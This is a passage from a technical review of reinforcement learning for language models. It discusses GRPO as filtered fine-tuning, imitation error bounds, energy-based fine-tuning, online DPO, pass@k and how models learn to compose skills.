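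Hanna and Corrado first show that an optimal policy never thinks. Thinking earns no reward and delays later reward, which the discount factor γ then shrinks, so it would be better to skip the thought and take the action it leads to. But a policy that isn't yet optimal can benefit from thinking. They prove that an improvement step selects a thought only if the current policy would do better from the new thought state than from the old one. Suppose the best immediate action has a Q-value of 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The policy should think if the thought leads to a value of 0.7, which is discounted to 0.63, but act if the thought leads to a value of 0.55, which is discounted to 0.495.

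Reasoning can therefore emerge when the starting policy already contains better behaviour that a thought can trigger. The proofs assume that the world doesn't change while the policy thinks and that rewards are never negative, since a policy could otherwise think just to delay a negative reward.

The first result applies less well to language models. With the usual γ of 1, thinking does not reduce the return until the model reaches its length limit. The proof also assumes that a policy can choose the right action in every state, which a real network may be unable to do without writing out intermediate results.

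Hanna and Corrado tested the condition on eleven language models by asking for the sum of five four-digit numbers. When the prompt ended with the question, accuracy was at most 7.2%. When it also contained the correct running totals, accuracy rose for every model, for example from 5.1% to 96.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. This confirms that a good thought can raise the value of a prefix. But Hanna and Corrado supplied the totals, which left the models only one addition to do, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would write such a thought themselves.

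They also trained a small transformer to move around a 5 × 5 grid. In the training examples, the symbol A came before a walk to the lower right corner and B before a walk to the upper left. The new task was to visit both corners in that order, with a reward only at the end. A network that could write A and B learned this much faster than one that couldn't, and networks without the earlier training never learned it. The trained network wrote A, walked to the first corner, wrote B and walked to the second.

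This has the same mechanism as the error with the boxes. In the training examples, an A indicated where the walker was going, and the network continues from its own A in the same way. An A that the network wrote can therefore determine where it goes next, even though it gives no information about where a prize is hidden.

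## How much of classical reinforcement learning is left?

In a textbook reinforcement learning problem, an agent starts with random actions in an unfamiliar environment. It has to discover which state each action leads to, and the environment supplies the reward. Training a language model differs in four ways.

| | Textbook problem | Language model | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | Unknown and often random | Appending a token gives one known prefix | There are no dynamics to learn |
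| Restarts | Usually only from an initial state | From any prefix | Repeated sampling can measure a prefix's value |
| Starting policy | Random | A pretrained model that already writes sensible text | Early attempts often earn some reward |
| Reward | Part of the environment | Often a second network fitted to human judgements | Training can exploit that network's errors |

Transitions are known and generation can restart from any prefix only when no user or tool adds text. Apart from the learned reward, the differences from classical reinforcement learning make the problem easier. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that what remains is a form of supervised learning.

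### From GRPO to filtered fine-tuning

Samineni and colleagues examine the MDP that DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model. Each state consists of the prompt and the model's own past actions. The only reward is a 1 or 0 for the final answer, and GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. They conclude that the problem is a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the complete response, assembled one token at a time, as a single action.

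They support this by simplifying GRPO's objective. Without the KL penalty, the objective for a group of G responses to one prompt is

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(wᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ) Âᵢ)

where wᵢₜ is the importance ratio of the t-th token in response i, and Âᵢ is the advantage of that response. If every ratio lies inside the clipping range, clipping has no effect and the minimum is just wᵢₜ Âᵢ. If a fraction p of the group is correct, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The advantage then has only two possible values:

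A⁺ = √((1 − p)/p) for a correct response

A⁻ = −√(p/(1 − p)) for an incorrect one

Write gᵢ for the average of wᵢₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) over the tokens of response i. The gradient of the objective is

(1/G) × [A⁺ × (sum of gᵢ over correct responses) + A⁻ × (sum of gᵢ over incorrect responses)]

For fresh samples, every ratio is 1 and gᵢ is the gradient that supervised fine-tuning would use on response i. The correct responses therefore contribute ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own successes. Earlier methods such as STaR and RAFT also do this. They sample responses, keep the correct or high-scoring ones, fine-tune on them and repeat, which Samineni and colleagues call filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The incorrect responses contribute the same kind of gradient with a negative sign. Samineni and colleagues' own version gives correct responses a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight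 of −1, instead of using A⁺ and A⁻.

### The reduction also runs the other way

Weighting correct responses by 1 and incorrect ones by −1 is the same as weighting each response by 2 × (r − ½), where the reward r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Apart from the division by length, this is REINFORCE with a constant baseline of ½ and a doubled step size. Fine-tuning on correct responses alone weights each response by r, which is REINFORCE with no baseline. If this weighting makes GRPO supervised learning, then REINFORCE, the policy gradient method Williams published in 1992, is also supervised learning.

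Samineni and colleagues also see dividing credit equally as a departure from reinforcement learning, which normally judges an action by the rewards that follow it. But when the only reward comes at the end and isn't discounted, the same reward follows every action. Under those conditions, REINFORCE would also give equal credit to every step of a robot's walk.

The bandit description has a similar weakness. A maze with fixed walls and one entrance is also a bandit if each complete list of moves counts as one action, but a learner that treated every route as a separate option would ignore the corridors that many routes share. A language model also has far too many possible responses to learn about one at a time. Training works because responses share prefixes and the network applies what it learns at one prefix to similar ones.

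Ordinary supervised learning also has no negative weights. Its loss reaches a minimum when the model's distribution matches that of the data. The loss on an incorrect response with a negative weight has no minimum, because the response's log-probability can fall without limit. Unlike in supervised learning, the examples also come from the current model, so the dataset changes as the model does.

The algebra covers only some methods. A learned reward model gives graded scores, so responses don't fall into two classes with one weight each. VinePPO and PPO with a critic can give different advantages to tokens in the same response. With several updates per batch, ratios leave the clipping range and clipping affects the result, as the *CPGD* experiments showed. When a tool or a customer writes part of the text, the state contains more than past actions. Yuan and Xie's puzzles suggest that the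 choice of state matters even without outside text.

### Results on school maths and Countdown

Samineni and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K and on Countdown, a game where the player combines three or four numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. The table gives test accuracy for two Qwen2.5 models.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
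|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Filtered, correct and incorrect | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |
| Filtered, correct only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Filtered, incorrect only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |

On GSM8K, filtered fine-tuning with both correct and incorrect responses scored within two points of GRPO. This was also true of two larger models, where PPO with a critic scored about the same. The gaps were larger on Countdown. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat filtered fine-tuning with both kinds of response by 5.5 points, and filtered fine-tuning with correct responses only by almost 18.

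GSM8K is a weak test of equivalence because much of the gain may come from learning the answer format. The instruction-tuned DeepSeekMath model, already trained to solve maths problems, scored 0.07% before this training and over 80% afterwards. Training only on incorrect responses also worked about as well as GRPO on GSM8K, which would make sense if training mainly eliminated badly formatted answers.

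Another result is evidence against equivalence. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored 40.8% on MATH-500 before training. After training on GSM8K, it scored 34.0% with GRPO and 49.4% with filtered fine-tuning. The tables don't report the variation between runs, so the 15-point difference could come from the weights, the KL penalty or an unlucky run.

The experiments support the narrower conclusion that GRPO's exact weights matter little on short problems. Ahmadian and colleagues found something similar when they removed the critic from RLHF. Long reasoning is different, since PPO with a repaired critic beat GRPO on competition problems.

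Samineni and colleagues also use their account to explain reports that random rewards improve Qwen models. They argue that random rewards disturb only the advantage estimates, which filtered fine-tuning doesn't need. But filtered fine-tuning still requires knowing which responses are correct, and a random reward doesn't indicate this. Without clipping, the average gradient from a random reward is zero, so the improvement must have another cause.

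### Why responses grow

DeepSeek presented R1's growing responses as a sign that the model had learned to reflect on and check its work. Samineni and colleagues attribute most of the growth to the way GRPO spreads an advantage over tokens. In their Countdown runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, incorrect responses first became shorter and then much longer, both with GRPO and with filtered fine-tuning on correct and incorrect responses. Correct responses grew only slightly. With fine-tuning on correct responses alone, lengths hardly changed.

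The pattern fits the length normalisation described earlier, which weakens the penalty per token in long wrong answers. Equal credit alone wouldn't produce this bias, because the ordinary policy gradient also gives every token the same multiplier but doesn't divide by length. The division by length doesn't explain all of the growth, since responses also became longer with Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising.

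### How imitation errors build up

If GRPO mostly filters the model's own responses, its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning must come from sampling those responses and scoring them. The usual argument for sampling is that a fixed fine-tuning text doesn't contain the model's own mistakes.

Suppose a model makes a mistake at one token in 10,000. If mistakes didn't spread, a response of 1,000 tokens would contain 0.1 wrong tokens on average. If the first mistake made every later token wrong, the average would be about 48, and doubling the length would roughly quadruple it. This quadratic growth led robotics researchers to develop online imitation, in which an expert labels the situations that the learner encounters.

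Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the growth isn't inevitable. Their analysis uses the fact that next-token training maximises the probability of entire demonstrations. In the simplest case, the expert always acts the same way in a given state, the total reward lies between 0 and R, and the learner chooses among N policies that include the expert's. With n demonstrations, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

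8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The length of the response doesn't appear. For a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.014 for any length. The older bound multiplies a similar expression by the length, so at 1,000 tokens it guarantees nothing.

The proof counts how often a trajectory contains at least one disagreement between the learner and the expert. The two take the same actions until they first disagree, so the count is the same whichever of them generates the trajectories. The earlier example kept the error rate per token fixed as responses grew, but the theorem implies that longer demonstrations lower that rate, because they contain more information about the expert.

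Human text is varied, so most prefixes have no single correct next token. When the expert varies in this way, the shortfall decreases only with the square root of n, but it still doesn't depend on length. Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert online can't improve these guarantees in general, though it helps in special cases. In one constructed problem, the expert's first move is hard to imitate, but a wrong move is easy to repair on the next step. An online learner can practise the repair, while a learner with fixed demonstrations has to master the first move.

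These results compare two ways of imitating an expert. They don't cover a learner that receives a score and could outperform the expert. They also assume that the network can represent the expert's policy. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes didn't increase the learner's shortfall. In a text task, where a transformer had to close brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex network that longer sequences required.

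Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when no available model matches the target. They measure the distance between response distributions by the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 2. If the best available model is at a distance of 0.0005, next-token training on responses of 1,000 tokens can choose one 1,000 times as far from the target, up to a constant factor. Any objective that sums a separate loss for each token has this problem, including those for online imitation. A method that compares whole responses can avoid it in principle. However, Rohatgi and colleagues show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can avoid most of this increase in distance for a simple class of models.

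This qualifies Blondel and colleagues' defence of teacher forcing. The model with the lowest possible next-token loss takes the future into account, but a network of limited size may not be able to match it. Such a network has to make compromises, and the next-token loss doesn't weight them by their effect on whole responses.

### Learning from samples without a verifier

Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT) tries to correct errors in the model's own text without a verifier or preference labels. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, start with a prefix from a human text and have the model write several continuations of eight tokens. A frozen copy of the original model turns each continuation, and the human one, into a vector of features φ. With n continuations, continuation j gets the reward

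2 φⱼ · φ_human − (2/(n − 1)) × (sum of φⱼ · φₖ over the other continuations k)

The reward is higher when a continuation resembles the human text and lower when it resembles the model's other samples. Without this penalty, the model would be rewarded for always writing whatever came closest to the human text on average. With it, the REINFORCE update moves the average features of the model's continuations towards the average for human text. The reward depends on what else the current policy writes, so it isn't the fixed function of states and actions that a textbook MDP requires.

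The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on programming questions. Held-out loss measures how well the model predicts the tokens of human-style reference solutions, and lower is better.

| Training | Held-out loss | Solved with likeliest tokens (%) | Solved within 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 48.4 | 71.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.289 | 48.3 | 72.8 |
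| Reinforcement learning with unit tests | 0.774 | 53.5 | 75.2 |
| EBFT | 0.207 | 54.8 | 77.1 |

EBFT matched reinforcement learning on accuracy without running any tests on the code. It also had a lower held-out loss than supervised fine-tuning, which is surprising because supervised fine-tuning minimises that loss directly on the training data. A version of EBFT with no next-token term had a lower held-out loss than supervised fine-tuning too. The extra signal apparently helped the model generalise, which the theory of imperfect models doesn't predict.

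A separate run on raw code gives clearer evidence about sampling. The two methods had almost the same held-out loss in that run, 0.499 and 0.501, but EBFT solved 52.4% of problems in one attempt and supervised fine-tuning solved 46.7%. So two models can predict human text equally well but differ in what they write. EBFT also uses more computation per update and gets richer feedback from the feature network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. Jelassi and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters.

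### Sampling without new human judgements

In RLHF, the reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO uses directly. That model then scores new responses from the policy, so the scored responses add no new information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and both stages reach their optimum.

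Sampling from the model doesn't help by itself either. Swamy and colleagues consider fine-tuning that also lowers the probability of the model's own samples, all with the same weight. The gradient from those samples is zero on average, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient. The samples become useful only when they are given different weights.

In practice the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues used ordinary DPO and an online version to train Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with the same optimiser and settings for both. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, scored them with a reward model trained on the original preference pairs, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Its win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and one round of it also improved a model that had already finished ordinary DPO.

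The researchers tested several explanations for the gain. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which suggests that the amount of sampled data wasn't the cause. The gain also remained when all the preference pairs came from a single model, so it didn't depend on a reward model trained on more varied text.

"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" favours the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple reward model can learn to judge from a limited number of preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies. DPO's log-ratios represent advantages, which can be much harder to learn than a score for finished text.

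If this is right, the benefit of online training should disappear when writing is as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. Online training gained at most about one point on two-word summaries. It gained nothing when the reward was word overlap with a reference summary, where a model that knew the reference well enough to judge could copy it.

Both results fit the prediction, though the two-word task may also have left less room for improvement, and GPT-4o replaced the human labellers. The results also bear on the bandit argument. When the response is a single token, one softmax converts the rewards into the optimal policy, which leaves nothing for reinforcement learning to compute. In longer responses, the value of each early token still has to be computed, even if the developer describes the whole response as one action.

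### The dispute over pass@k

Training on sampled responses can only reinforce responses that the model produces. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k is the average of this chance over a set of problems. It measures reliability when k is small, and the share of problems the model can solve at all when k is large.

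*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, reports that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows as training with automatically checked answers progresses. The tuned models' solutions were ones the base models would already plausibly write, and six training algorithms gave similar results. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did add new ways of reasoning, which makes sense because the stronger model supplies responses that the model being trained wouldn't have sampled.

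A tuned model can be more reliable than its base model and still solve a narrower range of problems. Suppose the base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem, while the tuned model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. On one attempt, the tuned model solves 70% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves 99% and the tuned model still solves 70%. A milder version of this appeared when Zhang and colleagues' mixture of base and tuned tokens overtook the tuned model at 256 attempts.

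Guessing also succeeds more often when k is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time and within 1,024 about 64% of the time. A base model's success at large k therefore doesn't prove that it can reason its way to the answer. The narrowing also doesn't happen in every case. In Jelassi and colleagues' programming experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts, although 16 is too few to test the claim about the outer limit.

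### What the starting model has to cover

Coverage is the probability that the pretrained model gives to good responses. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that later training and picking the best of many samples can succeed if and only if coverage is high enough. It also finds that next-token pretraining tends to improve coverage faster than it improves the next-token loss, which could explain why that loss is a poor predictor of later success.

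The policy gradient shows why coverage matters. The gradient of a success probability p is p × ∇ log p, so it is tiny when success is rare. In a group of responses with no successes, every advantage is zero. If each group has 64 responses, 47% of groups contain at least one success when p is 1%, but only about one group in 16,000 does when p is one in a million.

Better exploration might avoid this. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that, for models whose logits are a linear function of fixed features, the running time of an algorithm that can only sample from the base model must grow as coverage shrinks, even though the algorithm may need few scored responses. Under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores from intermediate prefixes can rely on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses.

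If a solution needs ten particular tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, it writes all ten about once in 10 billion attempts. A learner that could tell after each token whether that token was correct would need about ten tries per token, or 100 in total. Restarts and prefix values, which the bandit description leaves out, would make this reduction possible. But the learner needs feedback on unfinished responses, and a single score at the end provides that only if some continuations already succeed.

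### Building rare responses from common ones

Training can also reach a rare response by starting with easier tasks. Suppose a task consists of several steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.1. It solves a two-step task 1% of the time, which is often enough for GRPO to learn from. If that training raises the probability per step to 0.9, and the improvement carries over to longer tasks, the model solves a ten-step task 35% of the time. The original model would have solved it once in 10 billion attempts on average.

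Several experiments suggest that something like this happens. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes one from 2025 by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who taught models functions such as f and g but withheld the composition f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn composition and apply it in new settings. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, one of the two tasks on which Samineni and colleagues based their case. They drew each solution as a tree of arithmetic operations and found that training carried over to problems with more numbers and to tree shapes absent from training.

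These experiments give better evidence than pass@k on public benchmarks, because the researchers controlled what the models had seen. But the tasks are small and artificial. Withholding the compositions rules out copying from the fine-tuning data, but the starting model may still have given these new combinations of known parts a modest probability.

A model also has to learn the separate skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 36.93% on a test of unseen combinations after learning the separate skills by supervised fine-tuning and then training on combinations with reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on separate skills isn't enough. Models trained on single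 insertions or deletions gained little or nothing on tasks that mixed the two, while models trained on mixed tasks improved on both kinds of task.

Progress was uneven even where combinations did emerge. Park and colleagues found that models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on trees with most of their operations on the right. *Primitives and Paths* cites work by Qin and colleagues on mathematical problems, in which reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they could already plan. The models still failed on less familiar problems because their planning was weak.
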